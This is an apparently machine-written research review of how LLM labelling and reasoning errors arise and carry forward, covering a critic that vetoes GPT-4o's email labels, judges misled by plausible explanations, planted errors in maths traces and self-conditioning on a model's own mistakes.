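Two of the codes needed extra instructions. For Mentor Engagement, the prompt included instructions to be suspicious when authors say they are mentors without linking the project's condition to their involvement, and a reminder that how long someone has been a mentor doesn't show how good the mentoring was. These instructions were based on mistakes found in the audit, so they gave the critic more specific guidance than a request to check its work.

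### What the critic caught

The researchers used the critic on the four codes with the most false labels. The counts below follow from the rates they published for the audited emails. The F1 scores are their estimates for the whole collection:

| Code | False labels vetoed | Valid labels vetoed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
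| Mentor Engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Policy Compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Technical and Market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The critic raised the share of Mentor Engagement labels that were valid from 47% to 81%, but also removed a quarter of the valid labels. It missed five of the 12 false Policy Compliance labels, perhaps because a debate about a rule is hard to distinguish from an appeal to that rule.

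The reported F1 gains range from 0.04 to 0.25, but the two largest are probably too high. The critic can only remove labels, so it can't increase the number of correct ones. Yet the published F1 scores and positive rates for Mentor Engagement imply that correct labels rose by about a fifth. The researchers probably combined results from the audit with positive rates from a random sample of 150 emails. In that sample, seven emails had the label before the critique and five after, whereas in the audit the critic removed 34 of 60 labels. Using the audit's counts, F1 would rise from 0.55 to about 0.62 for Mentor Engagement and from 0.52 to about 0.60 for Technical and Market.

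The researchers also wrote the critic's prompt after studying errors in the same audited emails, so the critic may do worse on new ones. The critic reviews only positive labels, so it can't recover cases that GPT-4o missed. The researchers suggest checking a sample of negative labels and, if many are wrong, running a critic on the negative labels too.

The critic's success doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o understood the definitions all along, even though it resembles the way models that snowball reject their own false claims in a new session. The critic's prompt contained a different question from the labelling prompt. It also described the likely mistakes, which may have given the model what it lacked.

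### Whether the critic should see the original rationale

A critic that reads a persuasive but mistaken rationale may adopt the same misreading. Dunivin and colleagues didn't compare their critic with one that hadn't seen the rationale. Their human auditor also read the rationales, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the auditor's judgments towards the model's.

The clearest evidence that explanations can mislead a reviewer comes from questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge the same proposed answers with and without an explanation. On average, adding an ordinary explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%. When a model had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer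 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic text that gave no specific support.

Explanations also made the models about 11 percentage points less likely to reject correct answers. The models became more lenient in general, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given them.

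Text-only results for GPT-4o, the model in the Apache study, are more reassuring, because seeing another model's reasoning barely changed how often it judged answers correctly. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge Qwen3-8B's answers with and without its reasoning in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 74.0% of the time in both conditions on one set of factual questions. On another set, they were right 78.8% of the time without the reasoning and 78.4% with it. Weaker judges did much worse. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of its own answers to the first set without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, although only 23.2% were correct.

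GPT-4o was judging another model's answers there, whereas the Apache critic reviewed GPT-4o's own labels. That difference may matter. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were.

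An alternative is a blind second reading, in which the model labels the text again without seeing its earlier answer. This removes the earlier answer's influence, but a model that misread the input once will often misread it again. When Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. GPT-4o could likewise repeat its mistake about mentors in the Apache emails.

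A narrower question worked better. The researchers had each model name a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. In an initial test, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. A more developed version reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points more than the best blind method. The equivalent for the Apache emails would be to ask a fresh copy of the model, "Which sentence, if any, says how well the mentors did their job?" The extra clauses for Mentor Engagement direct the critic to much the same point.

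Using a different model as the critic doesn't reliably help either. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), three models labelled 1,881 tutor messages to students. Their average agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.64 when each model reviewed its own labels, and to 0.44 when a different model reviewed them and could see the original rationale. Results varied widely by pairing, and some pairings reduced agreement. The study had no blind condition, and Gemini, one of the three models, had helped produce the reference labels.

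A critic can also reject correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. This did little damage, because the model usually gave the same answer again when asked to revise it. In the Apache study, however, a veto is final, so every wrong veto removes a correct label.

The missing experiment would compare three versions of the Apache critic on the same emails: one given the label and rationale, one given only the label, and one given neither. The reference labels would have to come from people who hadn't read the rationales.

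### Concepts the model already holds

A model may misapply a definition because it learned a different meaning of the term in training. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this" in an online game. The comment might count as toxic because it insults another player, but it wouldn't count as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group. A model trained on millions of discussions of toxicity starts both tasks with the meaning of the word it learned from them.

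The same researchers tested this idea in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026). They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and compared the answers with the definitions used in six datasets. Software called a sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers averaged the similarity scores from six encoders:

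DSF = (1/6) × Σ_e similarity_e(model's explanation, dataset's definition),

where the sum runs over the encoders e. DSF stands for definition-specific familiarity. It needs no labelled data, so a project could measure it before choosing a model.

Across the 54 pairings of model and dataset, models with higher DSF tended to label more accurately. The raw correlation was 0.74, but some datasets are easier than others for every model. The partial correlation, which in effect compares models only on the same dataset, was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so DSF accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Three measures of whether the models had memorised the texts showed no positive relationship.

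The 0.41 figure comes from prompts that named the task but didn't define it, so the model had little to rely on except its own concept. The partial correlation was 0.53 when the prompt included both the definition and four labelled examples, which is the more relevant result for codebooks. A model's prior concept therefore still predicted its accuracy after it had received the official definition.

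This evidence is correlational, so a model whose explanation resembles a definition may be better at the task for other reasons. Nearly all the data concern toxicity. The measure could also miss the kind of error found in the Apache emails, because two descriptions of mentor engagement might get very similar scores even if only one excluded emails that merely mention a mentor. Nobody has measured DSF for the Apache codes.

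Casanova and colleagues also counted how often a fuller prompt corrected a label that a model had got wrong when given only the task's name. Definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts corrected 34.8% of these errors, but only 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence in the wrong label.

The definitions did affect the models' labels, though. When the researchers substituted a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the models labelled fewer texts as toxic, and with a broad definition of gaming toxicity they labelled more. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so high confidence doesn't show that a model has applied the intended concept.

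Training on labelled data may not fix the problem. Mishra and colleagues shuffled codebook definitions among labels, then repeated the test after fine-tuning two small models on human-labelled political texts. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models followed the original pairing of label and definition more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the supplied definitions more often in only one combination. Changing the labels on examples in the prompt to match the shuffled definitions had a much larger effect. A project whose model misapplies an exclusion could therefore try adding examples of excluded cases, such as a mentor's bare vote, to the labelling prompt.

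### Separating model errors from ambiguous tasks

Some of a model's labels differ from human labels because the task is one on which careful people also disagree. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how many. The method applies to ordered labels, such as a grammar score from 1 to 4. It classifies an error of one level as a boundary error and an error of two or more levels as a conceptual error.

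Two trained people who didn't help to create the reference labels read the codebook and label about 40 texts. For each type of error, let h be the people's error rate and m the model's. The method then divides the model's errors into two parts:

due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

due to the model = m × m / (h + m)

Suppose people make boundary errors on 10% of texts and the model makes them on 40%. The method then attributes 8 percentage points of the model's error rate to the task and 32 to the model.

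Xu and colleagues applied this method to four educational datasets. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all the improvement was in the part of the error due to the model. The part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point in every dataset and stayed fairly stable across prompts. The researchers take this as support for the method.

But the formula produces much of that stability by itself. If a better model reduced the 40% error rate in the example to 30%, the part attributed to the task would fall only from 8 to 7.5 points, whatever the true cause of the errors. The formula also compares overall error rates without checking whether people and the model made errors on the same texts. If both had an error rate of 20%, the formula would attribute half of the model's errors to the model itself, even though it did as well as trained people. The human test is still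 useful without the formula because it shows how much agreement a project can reasonably expect.

The Apache codes are yes-or-no labels with no order, so they need a different approach. Tai and Li have a reviewer read five to ten examples of each common disagreement alongside the codebook. They count a disagreement as a model error only when the written rule clearly supports the human label. If the rule supports the model's label, or if people labelled similar texts differently, the problem is in the reference labels. If the rule is vague or contradicts itself, the codebook needs clearer wording. Some cases can't be settled until the researchers decide on a new rule.

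In a codebook on political violence, for example, the definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a later clarification applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li resolved the conflict and clarified when to use the category "Other". The same model's F1 score for "Other" then rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new texts.

By this test, labelling a mentor's bare vote as Mentor Engagement is a model error, because the codebook already excluded it. Labelling many of the policy debates as Policy Compliance is not, because the original definition didn't require an email to use a rule to judge a project. Dunivin and colleagues saw the need for that requirement only after auditing GPT-4o's labels. They then tightened their coding rules and corrected some of the human labels.

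## A wrong first step in mathematical reasoning

Labelling studies mostly record that a bad rationale and a wrong label occur together, which leaves open whether one caused the other. This is easier to test in mathematics, where a researcher can plant a known error at a chosen step, let the model continue, and compare its answer with the correct one. Such experiments show that an early error can lower accuracy, and that an error near the end can lower it more because a step that late is almost the answer itself.

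### Good and bad first steps

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied models that write long reasoning traces before they answer. They took 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, and sampled 64 traces for each. They defined the first step as everything up to the word "Alternatively", which usually introduces a new approach, so a first step could contain a full attempt at the problem.

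The researchers graded each first step by stopping the model there and making it answer immediately. They counted the step as correct if that answer was right. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, finished its reasoning, its final answer was right 79.7% of the time after a correct first step and 39.7% after an incorrect one. These figures cover the 38 problems that the model solved in some runs but not in others.

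A step can be "incorrect" in this sense without containing a mistake. If it sets up the right equations but stops halfway, the model may be unable to answer from there. The 39.7% therefore includes both traces that recovered from an error and traces that completed an unfinished solution.

Some of the 40-point gap may also reflect the difficulty of the problems. To check this, the researchers grouped problems by how often the model solved them. The gap was 43 points in the hardest group and 33 in the easiest, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it. But the groups were wide, and the hardest included every problem with a success rate of up to 33%.

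Liao and colleagues also report a correlation of r = 0.60 between a correct first step and a correct final answer. That figure can't come from the same traces as the 40-point gap. For two yes-or-no outcomes,

r = (0.797 − 0.397) × √[q(1 − q)] / √[a(1 − a)],

where q is the share of first steps that are correct and a is the overall accuracy. Whatever the value of q, the result is at most about 0.41. The researchers calculated the correlation "over all questions", which probably includes the problems that the model always or never solved. On those, difficulty alone would make the first step and the final answer agree, so 0.60 probably overstates the link within a typical problem.

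### Changing one number

In an intervention from the same study, the researchers took a correct final solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. In one geometry problem, the solution finds a length of 100/13 and adds 100 and 13 to get 113, but the altered version gives the sum as 103.

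| Model | Accuracy with the correct number | Accuracy with the wrong number | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

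The two versions differed only in the number, so the number caused the drop. The three largest models lost 14 to 25 points, compared with 66 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Unusually, Qwen3-8B was wrong more than a quarter of the time even when it started from a correct solution.

But this "first step" is a nearly complete solution, and the error is in its conclusion. A model that reads 103 can repeat it without building on it. The experiment is therefore closer to label-first output than to a rationale that opens by misreading a pronoun.

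The same researchers built a benchmark of flawed first steps, which are closer to an early misreading. In one problem, point D lies between E and C, and DE is 2. The flawed first step is EC = CD − 2, when it should be EC = CD + 2. Starting from such steps lowered accuracy by up to 11.4%, far less than a wrong conclusion did in most of the models above. But some of what the benchmark marks as wrong is correct, such as the assumption that each small square in a 2 × 2 grid has two shared and two unshared sides. The commercial models also received the first step in the user's message, where Tsui found that models are better at catching errors.

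### Choosing among openings

If a good first step leads to better answers, it may be worth generating many openings and continuing only the promising ones. Liao and colleagues generated the first 512 tokens of 64 traces and scored each opening with a reward model, a separate model trained to rate steps in mathematical reasoning. They continued the best 16 and took the majority answer. This saved up to 70% of the computation needed to finish all 64, and average accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point in any of the six models tested.

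Most of the saving came from finishing fewer traces. Running 16 traces without choosing among openings lowered accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with running 64. Choosing among openings added 0.9 to 3.3 points to the 16-trace result, a small gain next to the 40-point gap between good and bad first steps.

Help with the first step can matter more for weak models. In *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues used a larger model to guide smaller ones, which raised the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models by up to 24 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some of that gain may come from the larger model solving part of each problem.

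This method would be hard to copy in a labelling project. Its reward model was trained on mathematics, and nothing equivalent exists for a typical codebook. Scoring only the first 256 tokens also worked less well than scoring a longer opening, and many rationales are shorter than 256 tokens. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues propose using signals inside the model to learn to drop bad openings. This would remove the need for a separate reward model, but a project would presumably still need texts with known labels for the training.

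For the sister's post, a simpler version would be to sample several opening sentences and use a separate prompt to identify whom each one describes as suspended. If the answers differ, the project could send the post to a person. Sampling only the openings would save little compute, because the full rationale is short.

### Errors planted at the last step

Later errors lowered accuracy more than earlier ones in an experiment by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), which seems to contradict the idea that early errors matter most. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, they inserted single errors into correct solutions to GSM8K problems, then had Qwen2.5-7B continue from the error. In four-step solutions, a slightly wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.64 percentage points at step 2, 29.56 at step 3 and 51.69 at step 4. The researchers call this pattern late-stage fragility.

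They also swapped arithmetic operators, for example replacing a plus sign with a minus. An error at step 2 lowered performance by 43.97 points in two-step solutions, where it is the last step, but by only 17.91 points in three-step solutions. This suggests that the number of steps remaining matters more than the number already written, although the two sets contain different problems.

The paper's main results don't include errors at step 1, so they don't directly measure the effect of a wrong first step. The appendix also gives different figures for wrong numbers, with losses of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. If these figures are right, the position of a wrong number hardly mattered, but the paper doesn't explain why they differ from the main results.

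### Room for repair

Both sets of results can be true. A model can correct an early error in later steps, but few or no steps remain after a late error, and an error in the last step may already be the answer.

In an example from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. When the first step gave 120 ÷ 4 as 25, the model recalculated it as 30 and reached the correct total of 120. When the last step gave 90 + 30 as 115, the model reported 115. (The paper's captions appear to be swapped.) Liao and colleagues changed a number at the start of the trace, but it had the same role as the 115 because it was the stated result.

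*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) supports this explanation. Garcia gave models complete solutions, corrupted one third of the steps at a time, and asked for the answer. On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B mostly copied the last line when it stated the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution cut the model's accuracy by 76 points when that line was present, but by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, when only that line was removed.

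Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions never restate the answer. Their first steps extract quantities from the problem and name them, and the later steps calculate with them. On these problems, corrupting the *first* third of the solution lowered accuracy by 77 points. Corrupted early steps are the closest parallel to a misreading in a rationale, because early steps record what the source text contains and everything after depends on them. But the models were reading a finished solution, so they had less opportunity to correct the error than a model that is still writing.

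Larger models were much less likely to follow a stated answer that conflicted with the reasoning. When correct steps ended with a wrong answer line, the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models fell to zero or nearly zero. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so about 1% of the time. A large current model may therefore be much less likely to copy a wrong conclusion than the small models used in most of these experiments.

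### Harder tasks carry more errors through

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through correct reasoning by Gemma 2 9B, cut off the rest and had the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

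Early errors carried through in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for late ones. This is the opposite of late-stage fragility, but even the latest error came only three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, so the model usually had something left to work out. If the final step is excluded, an early error may do more harm because more of the later text depends on it.

The task mattered far more than the type of error. In a matched comparison, Jia and Mu planted wrong numbers in GSM8K solutions and in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The errors carried through in about 4% of the GSM8K cases and 64.5% of the arithmetic cases. The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high, because human annotators checked a sample of cases that a simple rule had classified as carried through and judged that the model had ignored the planted step in 40% of them.

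On GSM8K, the model usually ignored the error without mentioning it and reached the right answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models also often give a correct answer after reasoning that contains a planted error. In labelling, this would produce a correct label with a rationale that contains a misreading. A researcher who judged labels by their rationales would then reject some correct labels.

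MMLU is the closest of the three to labelling, because the model chooses from a few fixed options. Some of the planted sentences confidently presented a wrong option as correct or ruled out the right one. Carry-through ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". Questions in the latter category often depend on recall, and a model that can't reach the answer another way has little basis for rejecting a wrong sentence.

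### How failures develop in a trace

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors begin when models make them on their own, rather than what happens after an error is planted. The researchers split the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro mark each as valid or invalid, with some human checks. More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid occurred in the first 30% of the trace.

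After the error, the reasoning typically continued for a long time, with each step following plausibly from the last. In 43.5% of the traces, only one paragraph was itself invalid. A single misstep could therefore lead to a wrong answer without any further mistake. In the sister's case, "the employer acted against the person she complained about" follows correctly from "the company suspended the manager", so checking only that inference would not reveal the error.

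Two features of the method make these errors look earlier and more decisive than they are. The researchers counted a paragraph as invalid only if its error prevented a correct answer, which leaves out early mistakes that the model later repaired. They also measured position as a share of the whole trace, and failed traces were much longer than successful ones. An error in the tenth paragraph is halfway through a 20-paragraph trace but a tenth of the way through a 100-paragraph one. If the model keeps writing because it has gone wrong, the extra text makes the error appear earlier.

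Zhu and colleagues then returned to the last valid paragraph before each error and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The model could still solve those problems from that point, so the error depended partly on which continuation it happened to write. The other failures may have had an earlier cause, or the model may have rarely reached the right answer from that point. The model recovered in this test by restarting from before the mistake, not by repairing a mistake that remained in the text.

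The errors also coincided with brief rises in entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the next word must be "sister" or "manager", with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. If one word is certain, it is zero. Entropy can also be high for harmless reasons, as when a model could write either "company" or "employer", so a spike doesn't identify a misreading by itself.

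The researchers used these spikes in a method called GUARD, which works as follows:

1. At the start of a new paragraph, it checks whether the entropy is above the 90th percentile for the trace so far.
2. If so, it generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One is the model's usual continuation, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the others.
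4. When less than 20% of the token budget remains, it stops branching and ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait".

GUARD raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Most of that improvement depended on the last part of the method. Without it, accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the original. These results are therefore weak evidence that redirecting a model at an early error fixes its answers. A model writing a labelling rationale of a few sentences would also rarely use up its token budget.

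### What changes when the task is labelling

A short rationale gives the model little chance to correct a mistake. If the model writes "The company suspended the manager after the complaint" and then gives the label, that sentence is its only reasoning step. The sentence doesn't name the label, but it leaves only one sensible choice. If the rationale went on to summarise the whole post, it would reach the sentence about the sister being at home without pay, and the model might then correct itself.

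Labelling also offers fewer ways to notice an error. A model that has written 120 ÷ 4 = 25 can redo the division and get a different result. It has no comparable way to check who "she" refers to, whether a tweet is sarcastic, or whether a remark about a mentor concerns the quality of the mentoring.

Other features could make recovery easier. The source text stays in the prompt, so the model can use it again when it chooses the label. Many labelling decisions are easy for a capable model, and on easy tasks an error in the written reasoning often has no effect. The codebook can also help if it makes the model look for specific evidence that would contradict the misreading.

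The nearest evidence comes from models judging whether an answer is correct, a yes-or-no labelling task. Tu and colleagues inserted false facts into the reasoning accompanying each answer. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% with false facts at the end and 18.4% with false facts at the start. The false facts had more influence on the verdict when they came early, but the model seems to have treated them as a reason to reject the answer rather than accepting them as true. GPT-4o also read this reasoning as input rather than writing it.

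A labelling project could test whether an early misreading carries through to the label. It would take posts that the model normally labels correctly and plant a misreading as the first sentence of the rationale. The model would then write zero, two or five more sentences before choosing a label. A control group would start with a correct sentence of similar length and wording. If longer rationales reduced the effect of the misreading, the likely reason would be that they gave the model room to correct it. If the effect stayed the same, the model would only be elaborating the mistake in the extra sentences.

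## Whether a model's own errors cause further errors

An error in a model's output can affect later text in two ways. The model can carry the mistake forward, as when it keeps treating the manager as the person the company suspended throughout its rationale. It can also become more likely to make new mistakes, which researchers call self-conditioning. Experiments with long, repetitive tasks show self-conditioning in models that answer without reasoning, even very large ones. In labelling, this effect matters mainly when a model labels many texts in one conversation, and there is much less evidence for it in that setting.

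### Exposure bias

Language models train mostly on correct text, but in use they have to continue their own text, including any mistakes in it. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues. An early remedy was scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces some of the correct text with the model's own predictions during training.

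The argument appeared earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a driver who always stays in lane. A small steering error takes the car to a position that never occurs in the recordings, where the program is more likely to make another error, and the car slowly drifts off the road. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work on this problem and treats next-token prediction as a special case of imitation. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the program act for itself and has an expert label the right action in each situation the program reaches.

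Exposure bias explains why a model might handle its own mistakes badly, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or whether it persists after further training on the model's own output.

### The claim that success falls as (1 − e)^n

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a simple formula to argue that autoregressive models are unsuited to long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is

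(1 − e)^n.

With a 1% error rate per token, the chance that a 100-token output contains no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the first assumption. They argue that only 5–10% of tokens are "key tokens", where a wrong choice would seriously damage the output, and that the rest are almost always right. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

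(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k).

Clustering alone doesn't make long outputs reliable, though. In a 1,000-token text with an average error rate of 1%, the original formula gives a 0.004% chance of no errors. If all the errors fall on 50 key tokens, each of those must have a 20% error rate to keep the same average, and the chance of no errors is 0.001%. The reply holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume.

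There is good evidence that errors cluster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on one 50-step puzzle came from recalling the wrong name. But accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles got longer, mainly because a few kinds of error became more common. These results support the idea of key tokens but don't show that long texts have few of them.

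Recovery makes a bigger difference. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance r of returning to the right track at each step. In the long run, the chance of being on track is

r / (e + r).

If e is 1% and r is 10%, this is about 91%, and the model has effectively reached that level by step 100. The 37% is the chance that the model has never made an error, which matters much less for a label than for a proof. A model that misreads a pronoun and then corrects itself in its rationale can still reach the right answer.

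The formula also can't show whether errors cause further errors, because the chance of an error-free text depends only on how likely the model is to make a first mistake, not on what happens afterwards.

### Errors planted in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) report the main experiment on self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. It had to reply with only the new total, without any reasoning.

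All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model in the initial test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. The error rate at each turn also rose as the conversation went on, either because it was longer or because it contained more errors.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, judging only the latest update so that a model isn't penalised for inheriting a wrong total. If the history shows 60 when the total should be 57, and the next word is worth 25, 85 counts as correct.

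Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Every condition had the same number of turns, so the planted errors caused the additional drop.

Larger models lost much less accuracy as the history grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of learning from examples in the prompt. Wrong sums in the history serve as examples, and larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

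The planted errors may differ from those a model would make naturally. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. They acknowledge that judging the steps in such tasks is subjective.

In other tasks, a planted mistake persists without producing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, number each record in a long ledger. After at least 100 steps, Serval changed one of the model's own answers to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the numbers were still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later, because the model had continued to count correctly from the wrong number. An early misreading in a rationale probably works more like this.

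### Reasoning, checking and removing earlier answers

Reasoning before each turn removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which Ranzato and colleagues proposed in 2015 as a remedy for exposure bias, may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The other possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

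Asking an ordinary model to think step by step was not enough. Gemma 3 models still made more errors after a history with more errors, even when that history included written reasoning. The researchers also tried three other remedies:

- **Self-verification.** The prompt told the model to check its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.
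- **Majority voting.** Gemma 3 12B produced several answers per turn, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would. Taking the most common answer improved accuracy only slightly.
- **A shorter visible history.** Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns improved accuracy considerably, and the shortest histories worked best. This suits a running sum, where each total depends only on the previous total and the new word. Some of the gain may come from the shorter context, not from the removal of errors.

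Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on 48 mathematics problems that the user revealed over several messages. The models saw all the user's messages, with or without their own earlier replies. Keeping the replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, which was not statistically significant. Here too, removing the replies shortened the context.

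*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing a small coding model its own failed program lowered its success rate by 6.1 percentage points, while showing it two correct solutions to other problems had no effect. This suggests that the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. It is a reason to prefer a second reading of a post without the first label to one that includes it.

### Error rates after an error

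*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how often models make another error after one of their own. The models had to keep track of a changing state, such as the order of a list after a series of swaps. The error rate was 8.9% at steps that followed an error and 3.1% at steps that followed a correct one, a ratio of 2.87.

This ratio doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, because a hard problem can produce a run of errors by itself. Suppose that a fifth of the puzzles are hard, with a 12% chance of error at every step, and that the rest have a 1% chance. Suppose also that no error affects any other. Three-quarters of all errors then occur in the hard puzzles, so a step that follows an error is usually part of a hard puzzle. The error rate after an error is

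0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 1% = 9.25%,

and the rate after a correct step is 3.0%. These are almost the published figures, although errors in this example have no influence on each other. Errors may also cluster because they become more common later in a long trace, as Guo and colleagues argue.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on series of questions from real patients. After a wrong answer, the models got the next question wrong 35% to 44% of the time, 1.9 to 6.1 times the rate after a correct answer. Here too, the first error may not have caused the second, because a patient with an unusual condition could ask several hard questions in a row.

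Holding difficulty constant helps, but it doesn't isolate self-conditioning. Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations about topics such as budgets and stock levels, in which the questions didn't get harder. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. But each answer depended on earlier ones, so a single mistake could make many later answers wrong. The models' replies remained much more consistent and coherent than their accuracy would suggest, so a reader might not have noticed the decline.

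### Labelling many texts in one conversation

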